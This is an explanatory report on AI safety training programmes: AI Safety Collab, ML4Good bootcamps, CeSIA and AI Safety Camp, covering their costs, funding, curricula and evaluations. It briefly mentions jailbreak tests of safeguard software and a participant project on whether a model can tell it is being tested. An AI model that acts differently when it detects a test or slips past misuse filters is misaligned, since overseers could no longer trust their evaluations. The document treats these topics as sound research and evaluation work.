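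After the two German rounds, the organisers proposed making the course more demanding, with compulsory exercises, a final quiz or exam, stricter rules for certificates and an obligatory project with a small prize. They also wanted to ask applicants when they were free before forming groups, bring facilitators together halfway through, and recruit beyond effective altruism, for example among computer science and political science students. German participants would get readings on German and EU policy.

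Fewer than seven people or teams submitted a project proposal across the two German rounds. The project was still optional in 2025, and the winter 2026 announcement does not mention one. The Better Futures Fellowship, which is not for beginners, requires a project.

The organisers also proposed a follow-up survey three months after the course. It would cost very little and could show whether the people who planned a career in AI safety had applied for anything. AI Safety Collab does not appear to have published such a survey.

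## ML4Good: eight-day bootcamps that began in France

ML4Good, short for "Machine Learning for Good", runs eight-day residential bootcamps of lectures, coding exercises and discussion, whereas AI Safety Collab takes a few hours a week and fits around a job or a degree. About 20 people attend each bootcamp, and teaching, meals and accommodation are free.

The bootcamps began as a project of EffiSciences, a French non-profit that started in January 2022. It wanted more scientists to work on major global problems and chose to focus on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. By mid-2023 it had four employees and about 20 volunteers.

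### How EffiSciences settled on a bootcamp

EffiSciences spent its first year trying different ways to get French students into AI safety. Three of its members, Dana, Segerie and Berthet, compared the results in a 2023 retrospective.

| Format | Events and attendance | Result by mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ML4Good bootcamp | 2 bootcamps, 36 participants | 16 highly involved in AI safety |
| Accredited university seminar | 3 courses, 40 students | 5 seeking further training, 2 due to teach the course |
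| One-day version of the seminar | 3 days, 45 students | Cheap, and a promising filter for the bootcamps |
| EffiSciences' own hackathons | 2 events, 150 students | 3 highly involved |
| Hackathons with Apart Research, which runs short research competitions | 4 events, mostly people already in the field | 3 prizes, no finished publication |
| Talks | 250 students | About 10 still in contact |
| Self-study groups | 4 groups of 5 | Members soon stopped meeting |

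EffiSciences' hackathons cost about €12,000, or €4,000 for each of the three people who became highly involved. The bootcamps cost about €900 per participant, so the 36 places cost around €32,400, or roughly €2,000 for each of the 16 who became highly involved. Dana and colleagues regretted that the hackathon students had spent their time writing code instead of discussing the risks of AI. The talks also did badly, and the organisers concluded that they needed one-to-one contact to get people involved.

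The two groups of students were very different, though. Bootcamp participants had applied to spend ten days in a country lodge studying AI safety, while one of the hackathons was partly an assignment for a university course. Some of the gap between 44% and 2% must come from who took part. "Highly involved" is also a broad category, which includes people with AI safety internships or policy work as well as people who were still studying the subject, writing blog posts or leading discussion groups.

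Dana and colleagues therefore added a stricter measure, the "counterfactual full-time equivalent", which estimates how much full-time work on AI safety people would do in the coming months because of a programme. The two bootcamps together scored 7.4, an average of 3.7 each. The score is lower than the count of 16 highly involved people because some would work only part-time and some would have got involved anyway, but it does not separate these two effects.

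EffiSciences' activities together produced 23 full-time equivalents, spread over 43 people, including its own founders and volunteers. The bootcamps therefore accounted for about a third of the total, with 36 of the roughly 700 students EffiSciences reached.

These are the organisers' own estimates, and they extend only a few months ahead. Carolina Oliveira, who later helped to run ML4Good, told Gáspár in an interview in the first half of 2025 that the bootcamp had proved the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety full-time. The 2023 figures support the narrower claim that the bootcamps did better than the hackathons at producing people who were active soon afterwards.

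The comparison also shaped the course's length. ML4Good took much of its material from MLAB, a longer and far more expensive bootcamp, and from an existing introductory course on AI safety. Dana and colleagues thought most of the benefit came from getting people started, especially from showing students that they could do useful work within two years. On that view, a few more weeks of machine learning would add little.

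### Getting a place

A typical bootcamp attracts 130 to 150 applications, according to Oliveira. The staff invite about 40 people to an interview and accept about 20, or roughly one applicant in seven.

ML4Good added the interview recently. Staff used to choose participants from the written form alone, but applicants began using language models to write their answers, which can make them sound more enthusiastic than they are. Each interview takes about 15 minutes and has three or four questions, which are mostly about what the applicant plans to do next and less about technical background. Forty interviews take about ten hours, which is little time to spend on filling 20 places that cost about €1,500 each. ML4Good also warned on its summer 2026 form that it would reject any application written by AI.

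ML4Good's recruitment criteria have changed since the first bootcamps. *ML for Good*, an early French flyer from EffiSciences, listed strong motivation, a little coding experience and at least a year of higher education that included mathematics as requirements. By 2025 the staff were also recruiting people with jobs. Oliveira explained that the board expected AI to advance quickly and wanted people who could contribute straight away, and that experienced people are easier to place in a wide range of posts. For the 2026 bootcamps, ML4Good (2026) asked for people who had already taken a first step into AI safety, such as taking a BlueDot course or attending a local group's events.

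Each bootcamp serves its own region, partly to cut travel and partly so that participants can stay in touch. For a European edition in March 2025, ML4Good accepted only people living in the EU or Norway.

Accepted applicants agree to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation and can lose their place if they don't. In Singapore in 2025, the required reading was the first three chapters of the *AI Safety Atlas*, the textbook that AI Safety Collab also uses. ML4Good does not seem to have enforced the rule very strictly. *ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp Experience Report*, by a software engineer who attended the UK bootcamp in September 2024, suggests that the organisers check participants' progress beforehand. Participants also agree to answer surveys after the bootcamp. They pay for their own travel, but when Oliveira spoke to Gáspár, the organisers offered up to €180 towards it.

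### What happens during the eight days

The early French version was mainly a coding course. According to EffiSciences' flyer, participants spent the first six teaching days building and testing neural networks. On day three they wrote their own copy of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and on day five they studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They covered the AI safety literature on day seven and worked on projects for the last two days.

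By 2024 the balance had changed. *Reflections on ML4Good*, a participant's account of that year's German bootcamp, describes the content as about half technical and half non-technical. Participants still coded a version of GPT-2, but they also discussed how soon powerful AI might arrive, how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, and how governments might regulate AI.

At the UK bootcamp in September 2024, a normal day began at nine with two hours of lectures, usually one technical and one conceptual. Participants then worked through coding exercises, alone or in pairs, until lunch. In the afternoon they had another lecture and a workshop, followed by discussions and questions until half past seven. Sessions took up about eight and a half hours a day. Attendance was voluntary, but nearly everyone went to every session.

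The March 2024 edition in the same building ran until nine in the evening. *Experience Report ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp* says that the later sessions often became less productive, and recommends keeping a day or two free afterwards to recover. The shorter day in September suggests that the organisers had noticed this too. The Singapore edition a year later also finished at half past seven.

Participants disagreed about how technical the course should be. The September report describes some sessions as too hard for part of the group and suggests running an easier lecture in parallel. The German report repeatedly asks for more technical content. Both complaints come from teaching people with very different backgrounds together. In March 2024 the group ranged from undergraduates to people with years of postdoctoral research, and some participants had never heard of the alignment problem. The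 teachers suggested that one of the stronger students, who had almost finished a two-year AI degree, use the technical sessions to write critiques of papers. Unlike parallel lectures, this would not need more teachers.

Participants spend about the last day and a half on a project they choose themselves, which in Singapore meant about ten hours of work. One pair there studied the internal workings of models that process speech, and others studied questions such as whether a model can tell that it is being tested. But *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* describes many participants using the time to set up ways of holding one another to their plans for fellowships or field-building.

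The bootcamps also include career-planning sessions. In Singapore, participants discussed their plans with a partner and got feedback from the instructors. At the September 2024 UK bootcamp, participants set goals and committed to specific actions to take afterwards. One result was a writing group, which produced the September report.

None of these authors thought the bootcamp had made them an expert. The September author estimated that someone already set on interpretability would spend 95% of the time on other subjects. They valued the wide view of the field, the plan and the group of friends they gained. The biggest change for the March author was in attitude to AI governance, which had seemed closed to people with a technical background until the workshops showed how much the field needed them.

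These accounts are a good source on timetables and complaints but a weaker one on how well the bootcamps work. Their authors volunteered to write them, and the bootcamp's main coordinator commented on a draft of the Singapore report. Segerie, who founded ML4Good, says 98% of participants would recommend it. That is impressive, but people tend to be generous at the end of an intense and sociable week.

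### After the bootcamp

Once the bootcamp ends, ML4Good does little beyond sending updates and holding occasional meet-ups at conferences.

In November 2022 EffiSciences put 20 students, most of whom had attended a bootcamp, into four self-study groups. The remote groups struggled to agree on meeting times and soon gave up. Some members lost motivation once they were on their own, and hardly anyone asked the organisers for help. EffiSciences had more success with Friday meetings at the École normale supérieure in Paris, where participants had a talk and a discussion, then spent the afternoon working in the same room. Attendance rose from a couple of people to about 15.

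When a bootcamp recruits across Europe, a weekly meeting in Paris doesn't help participants who return to cities like Warsaw or Lisbon. They depend on local groups, and many cities don't have one.

### The governance and strategy track

ML4Good ran its first governance bootcamp in France from 17 to 27 July 2025. The technical track is for people with some technical background who want a job that uses it. The governance and strategy track is for people going into policy, operations, media or field-building and requires no technical knowledge. Oliveira hoped to attract people from think tanks, people with some government experience, and "super-connectors" who know many people and can introduce them to one another.

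ML4Good based its governance course on its technical one, but it is unclear how much it kept. In early 2025 it advertised for someone to write the governance curriculum for £7,000 to £9,000. According to ML4Good's *Governance Curriculum Developer and Lead Instructor*, that person would rewrite about 40% of the content, which implies keeping 60%. A few months later, Oliveira said that about 40% of the governance curriculum came from the technical one. Either the developer rewrote more than planned, or somebody confused the share rewritten with the share kept.

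The additions included workshops on governance frameworks, policy analysis, public speaking and finding the weak points of a plan, according to ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp*. Participants still learn how companies train language models and how researchers test them, but they do not have to build one. At a 2026 bootcamp in Lyon, the legal material included the EU AI Act, its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and the newer laws in California and New York.

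ML4Good has since specialised further. The Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board* advertised teaching roles at a five-day seminar for legal professionals in Britain in September 2026. The recruitment form for 2027 teachers also mentions a bootcamp for people who want to found organisations, and includes a question about biosecurity expertise.

### What a place costs

Oliveira put the average bootcamp budget at about €30,000. The cheapest had cost €22,000 for 20 people over eight days, and the most expensive about €40,000. The table also includes the early French bootcamps and a grant for the 2024 German bootcamp. The German bootcamp had 25 participants, according to *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024*, a blog post by a participant.

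| Bootcamp | Total | Participants | Per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early French bootcamps, 2022–23 | About €16,000 each | 18 on average | About €900 |
| Cheapest in Oliveira's account | €22,000 | 20 | €1,100 |
| Average in Oliveira's account | €30,000 | 20 | €1,500 |
| Most expensive in Oliveira's account | €40,000 | 26 | About €1,540 |
| Germany, 2024 (grant, not spending) | €53,000 | 25 | €2,120 |

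The bootcamp cost €40,000 and had room for 30 people, so a full course would have cost about €1,330 per participant. Four places went unfilled, which raised that figure by about €200, because a house, a cook and a teacher cost much the same for 26 people as for 30.

Pay is the largest expense, followed by the venue. Each bootcamp has at least one main teacher and two to four teaching assistants. An advert on the *Opportunities Board* that appears to be ML4Good's offered £2,600 per bootcamp, including 10 hours of preparation and 5 hours of work afterwards. Four people at that rate would cost £10,400, or about €12,000, which is 40% of an average budget.

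Oliveira believed that bootcamps probably cost more before ML4Good became a full-time organisation, because each set of organisers had to work everything out from scratch. The German grant is consistent with this, but the French figure of €900 is not, unless volunteers did work in 2022 and 2023 that ML4Good later paid for. That is possible, because EffiSciences had about 20 volunteers.

The average may leave out several costs. Oliveira named teachers, assistants, a cook and the venue but did not mention the salaries of the two full-time staff. If those salaries totalled €100,000 a year, spreading them over 12 bootcamps of 20 people would add about €8,300 to each bootcamp and raise the cost per place from €1,500 to about €1,900. The average may also leave out work by partner organisations.

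A bootcamp also takes up to seven working days, on top of the 10 to 20 hours of preparation. A student can easily fit this into the holidays, but an engineer may use up a quarter of their annual leave.

### Who pays for it

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the funder with the clearest record. It first funded the groups that ran individual bootcamps. In May 2024 it gave Effective Altruism Germany €53,000 for a ten-day bootcamp, and its *Effective Altruism Germany* (2024) mentions an earlier grant in June 2023. It also gave Dandelion Labs £82,300 for two bootcamps by ML4Good UK. EffiSciences received $205,000 in July 2023 for student programmes on climate and biological risks as well as AI, according to the funder's description as copied in Longterm Wiki's *EffiSciences*.

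After ML4Good became a separate organisation, it received grants directly. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) records a grant of £114,504 in January 2025. The website of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, lists a later grant of £709,496 over two years. The two grants total £824,000.

The second grant was worth roughly €830,000. Twelve bootcamps a year at €30,000 each would cost €720,000 over two years, so this grant alone could cover the bootcamps at their 2025 pace and leave about €110,000 for staff. Oliveira had no complaints about money, whereas ENAIS could not pay its discussion leaders. In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Coefficient Giving lists ML4Good among the training programmes it has funded, with BlueDot and MATS.

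CeSIA, which took over ML4Good from EffiSciences, reported around the end of 2024 that Erasmus+ had funded "some" of the bootcamps. Erasmus+ is the EU education and training programme best known for student exchanges. Segerie describes ML4Good as a programme funded by the European Commission, which is misleading about the programme as a whole because much of its funding came from Open Philanthropy.

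Neither Segerie nor CeSIA says which bootcamps these were or how much they received. The March 2025 edition is a plausible candidate because it excluded Britain and Switzerland, which were outside Erasmus+ at the time, while Norway takes part in the programme without being in the EU. But ML4Good may have excluded the two countries only because it had run bootcamps there before.

### From France to five continents

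Some participants in the first bootcamp formed a group in Lausanne called LAIA, which ran the first copy of the bootcamp in Switzerland in February 2023 with EffiSciences' help. EffiSciences next helped Yannick Mühlhäuser, Evander Hammer and Nia Gardner organise one in Germany. Gardner later became executive director of ML4Good.

Britain followed in 2024, with bootcamps in March and September at CEEALAR, a hotel in Blackpool where people can live cheaply while working on effective altruism projects. In July 2024 ML4Good held its first bootcamp outside Europe, in Brazil, with the Condor Initiative. CeSIA says that its participants started or revived four AI safety groups in Latin America, including one in Colombia. ML4Good later ran a bootcamp in Colombia with AI Safety Colombia, which may be the same group.

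By the spring of 2025, ML4Good had also held a bootcamp in Italy. One in Singapore followed that September, with 14 participants from seven Asian countries and territories, and bootcamps in South Africa and Canada were scheduled for 2026. In 2026, Segerie counted more than 20 bootcamps in addition to the first ones in France.

The schedule for Europe in 2026 combines two announcements, one for spring from ML4Good and one for summer and autumn.

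| Dates in 2026 | Track | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 11–19 April | Technical | Western Europe |
| 4–12 May | Governance and strategy | Europe |
| 6–14 May | Technical | Central Europe |
| 2–10 September | Technical | UK |
| 14–22 September | Governance and strategy | France |
| 26 September–4 October | Technical | France |
| 19–27 October | Governance and strategy | France |

*Spring '26 bootcamps*, a page on the spring round, lists France and Germany as the European countries. All seven bootcamps therefore seem to have been in France, Germany or Britain, with none in Switzerland or Italy. Within Europe, ML4Good now mostly brings people to a few countries. This makes sense for a small staff, since the bootcamps take people from all over Europe and a participant from Milan can easily get to Lyon. However, it also means that nobody in Milan learns how to run a bootcamp.

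### What made copying possible, and what strained it

In 2023 EffiSciences offered teachers, a programme, coding notebooks and advice on logistics to groups abroad, so local organisers did not have to write a course. ML4Good updates the programme between bootcamps but keeps the same core in each country.

Training new teachers is harder than copying notebooks. According to Oliveira, two experienced assistants can look after 20 people, but two new ones would struggle. ML4Good therefore sometimes pairs a head teacher with a second teacher who is learning the role, and good assistants can move up. This is slow, because a future head teacher needs to spend at least one whole bootcamp as an understudy.

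Local partners find the house and recruit in their own country. In its call for organisers, ML4Good estimated the work at about 150 hours over four months, including the ten days of the bootcamp. At ten hours a day, the bootcamp would leave 50 hours for preparation, or about three hours a week. A volunteer with a job could manage that, which helps explain why small groups were willing to take it on.

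In 2025 the strain fell on two full-time central staff, Oliveira and Gardner, who were responsible for 12 bootcamps, sometimes several at once. Oliveira admitted to not being the most organised person and said this caused mistakes. ML4Good's advert that year for a new director, *Executive Director / Co-Executive Director*, listed hiring, accounts, fundraising and strategy, as well as running bootcamps from start to finish, which could mean buying groceries or fixing the internet.

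Extra money can solve some of this. In April 2026 the organisation was looking for a full-time Governance Head Teacher in France, a post it had previously filled with short contracts. The 2026 schedule still had two European bootcamps overlapping in May.

Recruitment is a harder problem. Oliveira called marketing a "huge pain point", because ML4Good wanted motivated people from outside the circles that already knew about AI safety but did not know where to find them. Each additional bootcamp adds to the difficulty, since it needs about 130 more applicants to stay as selective. ML4Good has seven applicants for every place, but if most come through effective altruism groups or BlueDot, it is choosing among people already on their way into the field, and its counterfactual effect is smaller.

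### CeSIA, the organisation that grew out of it

In the 2023 retrospective, Dana and colleagues described the existing routes into research as "clogged" because students left the bootcamps keen to work on AI safety but could not find a first internship. EffiSciences planned to offer its own internships, open a research laboratory in Paris, persuade public institutions to create research posts, and speak to the French media about AI risks.

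CeSIA took on much of this plan. Segerie, who had led EffiSciences' AI safety unit since 2022, co-founded CeSIA in March 2024. Within its first year it had eight employees and three freelancers. CeSIA kept the accredited university courses that the same people taught, and moved the bootcamps into a separate organisation so that it could expand to ten bootcamps a year.

Beyond training, CeSIA's main technical project is BELLS, which tests the software that companies place around a language model to catch misuse. Every product it tested detected less than 34.2% of the jailbreaks in at least one set. CeSIA also held round tables with French regulators and the AI company Mistral, advised on plans for a national AI evaluation body, and contributed to the EU's Code of Practice. It advised French YouTubers too, and one of the resulting videos had more than three million views in a month.

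ML4Good and CeSIA have stayed close. Segerie supervised the governance curriculum and was due to teach at the first governance bootcamp.

The bootcamps probably mattered to EffiSciences more for the experience and reputation they brought than for their graduates. Its university courses did at least as much for its reputation, and CeSIA's founders might have set up a Paris organisation without the bootcamps. But CeSIA calls them the start of its work, and they gave the team a record to show funders before it had done any policy work.

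By 2026 CeSIA had a team of seven. It belongs to a consortium that will evaluate AI models for the EU's AI Office until 2028, looking at the risk that the models manipulate people. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* reports that in July 2026 it joined six other European organisations and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in urging the president of the European Commission to enforce the AI Act. Its founders have turned a student project into permanent jobs in Paris, although seven posts are few compared with the roughly 240 places that ML4Good planned to fill in 2025.

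## AI Safety Camp: part-time research teams

AI Safety Camp puts people into small teams that each spend about three months on one research project, usually alongside a job or a degree. The camp expects each team to produce something of its own, such as a paper, blog post, piece of software or policy proposal, whereas ML4Good teaches a course. The camp began in 2018 as a residential event in Europe, before ENAIS, AI Safety Collab and ML4Good existed, and has run mostly online since 2020.

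### From a hostel in Gran Canaria to the internet

In November 2017 Linda Linsefors went to an effective altruism conference in London, hoping to find other AI safety researchers to work with. She left with a rough plan to rent a place and invite people to try research together. Four co-organisers soon joined her, including Remmelt Ellen, who was still running the camp in 2026.

The organisers planned to start with a small pilot in a 12-person flat on Gran Canaria, a Spanish island where they knew people who could help with the venue. According to their 2018 report, 32 people applied and most of the applications were good, so the organisers booked a whole hostel instead. They accepted 25 applicants, and 21 came in April 2018. Participants proposed topics, formed five teams around the most popular ones, prepared online for about six weeks and then spent ten days working together.

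The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per participant. The organisers were volunteers and paid for some things themselves, so the true cost was higher. They aimed for at least three participants to get funding or a research post within a year, and reached that target in less than a month. However, many participants were already junior researchers or had decided to work on AI safety before the camp. The organisers knew of at least two participants, about one in ten, who had changed their career plans because of it.

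Two problems at the Gran Canaria camp shaped the later camps. The organisers accepted people on condition that they found a team, which left everyone uncertain for weeks. Senior researchers were also slow to answer requests for advice, so the advice might come too late if the organisers waited until the teams had chosen their topics. When they asked earlier, they often asked the wrong specialists.

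Some of the first participants organised the second camp in Prague with the Czech Association for Effective Altruism. The organisers planned the third for Blackpool, in the hotel that ML4Good later used, but held it in a hotel in Spain. Covid forced the fourth online at short notice. Ellen, in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* (2025), calls the third and fourth camps the weakest and says that both had very little money. Ellen was also burned out during the third.

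| Edition | Date | Place | Size, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2018 | Gran Canaria | 21 participants in 5 teams |
| 2 | October 2018 | Prague | At least 8 teams |
| 3 | 2019 | Hotel in Spain | At least 4 teams |
| 4 | 2020 | Online | 32 participants |
| 5 | 2021 | Online | 6 teams |
| 6 | January–June 2022 | Online | – |
| 7 | Autumn 2022 | In person, in Europe | About 6 small groups planned |
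| 8 | 2023 | Online | 14 teams |
| 9 | January–April 2024 | Online | 159 participants |
| 10 | January–April 2025 | Online | 32 projects |
| 11 | January–April 2026 | Online | 27 public projects |

Moving online did not obviously save money. The cheapest plan for a full online edition was $58,000, including $56,000 to pay two organisers. The move did allow the camp to grow, because it was no longer limited by the number of beds in a hostel.

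The camp may also have lost something by moving online. One alumnus of the 2018 camp thought its main value was encouraging participants to see themselves as people who could do research, and guessed that this works 20 times better in person. People who attended online camps tended to say they preferred working remotely, but they had not tried both.

### How a project gets a team

Participants chose their own topics in the first five editions, while mentors proposed the topics in the sixth. About three mentors were a little unhappy with the result, and another three were somewhat or very pleased. At least half the teams drifted from their mentors' plans.

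Since 2023, a research lead has proposed each project and worked on it with the team. Leads do not need to be well known. *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp* (2023) was open to anyone who was a year into a PhD, had completed an AI safety research programme or had done a research internship in the field. This avoided the shortage of senior researchers that the first camp had faced, but it put fairly inexperienced people in charge.

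*AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024) sets out the yearly timetable. People who want to lead a project submit proposals in September, and the organisers help improve them in October. Each proposal must explain how the work could reduce the risks from AI, and the organisers reject projects that they think would do more to make AI powerful than to make it safe. In November the organisers publish the accepted proposals and invite applications to join the teams. The leads interview applicants and choose their teams in December, and the work runs from mid-January to mid-April.

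Team members work about 10 hours a week and attend a weekly meeting, according to AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*. Over 13 weeks, that is around 130 hours each, or a little over three weeks of full-time work. One member usually acts as coordinator, scheduling meetings and checking on tasks so that the lead can concentrate on the research.

The organisers give individual feedback on every proposal, which they describe as the biggest bottleneck. Once the leads have their teams, the organisers have much less to do because they don't supervise the research themselves. Two people could therefore run an edition with 159 participants.

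### What participants said they got from it

In early 2022 an independent alignment researcher interviewed a sample of participants and mentors and wrote up the results as *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022). The researcher had expected the camp to be valuable mainly for helping people show employers what they could do, and then for the research itself. After the interviews, the researcher attributed about 35% of the value to "testing fit", which meant finding out whether one liked alignment research and could do it, 30% to signalling to employers, and about 15% to the research.

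Participants told the interviewer that the camp was too short for very ambitious work and that they mainly wanted to produce something they could be proud of. Some decided that alignment research was not for them, which the interviewer counted as a success. Mentors mattered less than expected. Most did not put in much time and were useful mainly for occasional advice and proofreading the final report.

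The percentages are one person's impressions, and the write-up does not give the number of interviews. Ellen broadly agreed with the percentages for the first five editions, but added that contacts made at the camp had mattered a great deal to some careers. Linsefors, who was not an organiser in 2022, found the post later and said it matched her view.

Most of the people interviewed had already spent a year or more thinking about AI alignment. The interviewer guessed that more than 2,000 such people might want a programme like this, enough for a second copy of the camp or about four variations on it. The interviewer assumed that only 10–20% of those interested had the time and motivation to apply.

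### One project: documenting training data

A team at the 2024 camp looked for a simple technical way for AI developers to disclose what they had trained their models on, as the EU AI Act requires for copyright purposes. Marcel Mir joined just after finishing a master's in technology law, with a thesis on the Act's transparency rules. Mir's job was to fit the technical solution to EU law on copyright, data protection and markets.

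The team, which included Ellen, drafted a minimal format for documenting training data item by item. In summer 2024 they sent their proposal to the AI Office's public consultation, and artists' organisations took an interest in it. By early 2025 Mir was still in contact with people in the working groups for the EU's Code of Practice and pressing them to adopt the idea. The project had received a $10,000 grant.

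Mir credited the camp with providing a way into AI governance and was about to move to Brussels to work for the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on digital rights. The camp gave Mir, a recent graduate, a first governance project and a network of contacts, and in 2025 Mir returned to lead a team of eight that wrote a course on legal weaknesses in the use of AI. It is harder to say what the proposal achieved, since a submission to a consultation may not change the rules.

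Few projects receive grants after the camp. Ellen lists 11 that did, worth about $1.4 million in total. The top three raised 83% of this, so the total is a poor guide to what happens to a typical team. The largest recipient worked on policy proposals for high-risk AI at the 2023 camp and raised $594,000, or 43% of the total. The second largest raised $305,000, more than a fifth of the total, for research on whether advanced AI can be controlled at all. Ellen, one of the camp's organisers, leads that project with the researcher Anders Sandberg.

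### The Arb Research assessment

In January 2024 the research consultancy Arb Research published an assessment of the camp by Holton and Yagudin, which the camp's organisers had commissioned for $10,000. Arb disclosed at the top of the assessment that its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp and had friends there. Sam Holton, who had no such ties, carried out the investigation, but both directors and the camp's organisers had a chance to comment on it before publication. The conflict of interest extends to the findings, because the assessment presents Leech as a typical example of a researcher the camp produced.

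Holton and Yagudin chose to count new researchers. They used a simple model from growth economics, in which a field's output is the number of researchers multiplied by their effort, their productivity and how well the field matches them to projects. They argued that only the number of researchers can grow without limit, and that a short part-time programme has little lasting effect on the other three. This argument suits the very long run better than the next ten years, when a few people choosing better projects might matter more than a few extra people. They also assumed that more AI safety research is good, that the camp does no harm and that established researchers gain nothing from it.

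They opened a survey to all 249 past participants, and 24 answered. They also looked up the publications of 101 people who attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, because people who reply to surveys tend to be the most pleased or the most annoyed. These camps were all online and took place long enough ago for participants' later careers to be visible.

| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
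| No publications on AI or AI safety before the camp, at least one after it | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, leaving out people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who said the camp was pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same, assuming the camp was pivotal for nobody who did not reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Publications from a participant's camp project, or from later work on it, did not count. Without this rule, anyone whose team wrote a paper would have counted as a new researcher. The second row also excludes people who were probably heading for a research career anyway. Holton judged 7.9% the most reasonable of the four figures and was 70% confident that 5–10% of participants become researchers because of the camp.

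The filter is sensible, but it cannot show what those eight people would have done without the camp. Someone with no research experience who applies to AI Safety Camp is already interested, and might have published a year later after a different programme. A comparison with rejected applicants would have helped. Even with a perfect filter, eight out of 101 is compatible with a true rate of 4% to 15% (95% interval). The method can also miss people like Mir, who went into policy work, because a search for academic papers could easily overlook such a career.

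Holton estimated the cost per new researcher by assuming 100 participants a year and the organisers' proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000.

| Annual budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

The published range of $12,000–30,000 per researcher includes only the two middle values. The full range runs from $6,000, for a cheap camp with a high success rate, to $60,000, for an expensive camp with a low one. For comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund paid an average of $53,000 a year to people training themselves for AI safety work.

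These figures exclude participants' time. A hundred people working 130 hours each put in 13,000 hours, or 1,300 to 2,600 hours per new researcher. Much of that time is useful to the participants whatever they do next, but most of the budget options did not include payment for it.

Holton expected that virtually everyone would have entered the field without the camp, and was surprised to find several clear examples of people who had changed course. Whether a new researcher is good value also depends on who pays them afterwards. If a university or company does, the camp's funder gets the later research for free. If that funder must also pay their salary, it may do better to support an established researcher.

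### From researchers to research years

A reader of the assessment asked how the camp compared with other field-building programmes in a model from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. The model measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, which weight each year of research by how valuable the work is. One of the assessors roughly estimated that if a new researcher does 10 such years and costs $30,000, the camp produces about 333 quality-adjusted research years per $1 million.

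Another reader thought this far too high. The model discounts future research by 20% a year, because work done sooner is worth more if powerful AI is coming soon. At that rate, even an endless career counts as only five years of research today, since 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... approaches 5. The model also counts a research engineer as a tenth of a research scientist.

The assessor accepted both points. Ten years discounted at 20% a year are worth about 4.5 years, which cuts 333 to about 150. Assuming half the new researchers are scientists, and counting only them, halves that to about 75. A three-year delay before people start work would roughly halve it again, to under 40.

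Those corrections do not change the most important assumption, that each new researcher would otherwise have done no AI safety research. Several alumni describe a smaller effect. Ariel Gil, whose team's project became an organisation called AI Standards Lab, estimated that getting a full-time job in the field would have taken at least a year longer without the camp. JJ Hepburn estimated the time saved at 18 months or more. Lucius Bushnaq, now at Apollo Research, thought that getting a job in AI safety would probably have taken at least a year longer, but that never getting one was also plausible.

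If the camp brings a career forward by one year, it adds about one research year instead of ten. The original calculation then gives 33 research years per $1 million, or about 17 after allowing for engineers. Whether the camp creates researchers or speeds up their careers therefore matters more than any of the corrections the two readers and the assessor discussed. MATS acknowledges that much of its effect comes from speeding up careers.

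### The funding crisis of 2024

When the assessment appeared, the camp had almost no money. In 2021 it had received $85,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $35,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's backers. Money for AI safety became much scarcer after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, because its founders had donated heavily to the field. The Long-Term Future Fund then declined to support the camp again. For the 2024 edition the organisers froze their salaries and worked as volunteers, as they explained in *AI Safety Camp 2024* (2023).

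That edition started with 130 participants in 26 projects. The organisers later put the total at 159, perhaps because some people joined after the start. Meanwhile they announced that they had no savings left to do this again and would not run a tenth edition without funding. One alumnus gave €5,000. Five other donors pledged $7,000 through Manifund, but Manifund would return the money unless pledges reached $28,000. That minimum would have paid for a reduced programme in which the organisers got the teams started and then left them to work on their own.

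### The critics' case and the replies

The appeal set off a long argument on LessWrong about whether the camp should continue. One critic suspected that funders had turned it down for good reasons. They argued that MATS had become more prestigious, so the strongest applicants would probably go there, and that the camp's recent publication record was weak. Of the papers the organisers listed, only two dated from after 2021, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop.

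Defenders replied that the list contained only eight papers, so two in the last couple of years was hardly a collapse. The list also left out nearly everything alumni had published after the camp. Publication can take years. A team at the first camp began a paper on how reinforcement learning behaves when the environment can predict the learner's choices, and the paper appeared at a major conference in 2021. Linsefors argued that most of the camp's value lies in what participants learn, and that direct output is therefore the wrong test.

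The critic also compared one camp report, on ways to stop AI systems from pursuing a goal too hard, with their own similar work, which had taken nine person-weeks and which they considered not quite good enough to publish. To the critic, the camp report seemed a little weaker and seemed to have taken about 24 person-weeks. A team member estimated 12 to 15, and said that the team were beginners who had spent much of that time learning the subject. By either estimate the camp was an inefficient way to produce research, as one would expect of a training programme.

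A harder objection was that the assessment counted new researchers. If a few people do most of the valuable work in a field, that count is a poor measure of the camp's value, which depends mainly on whether it changed the careers of those few. The organisers agreed that this was important and asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni for a second report. Those interviews would have helped, but would still have relied on alumni's guesses about what they would have done without the camp.

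The people who spoke up for the camp were mostly alumni who had done well. Several now work in AI safety, and one had given money. Their accounts are specific and often persuasive, but people who got little out of the camp had less reason to join the discussion. Linsefors mentioned one participant in the previous edition who regretted joining because they could have learned more by doing something else.

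Readers also disagreed about the organisers having paid for the assessment. One argued that hardly anyone publishes harsh criticism of a client, even when no further work is at stake, because people feel indebted to whoever pays them. Linsefors said she had wanted an honest answer partly to test her own beliefs. Ellen accepted that readers should treat the assessment with some caution.

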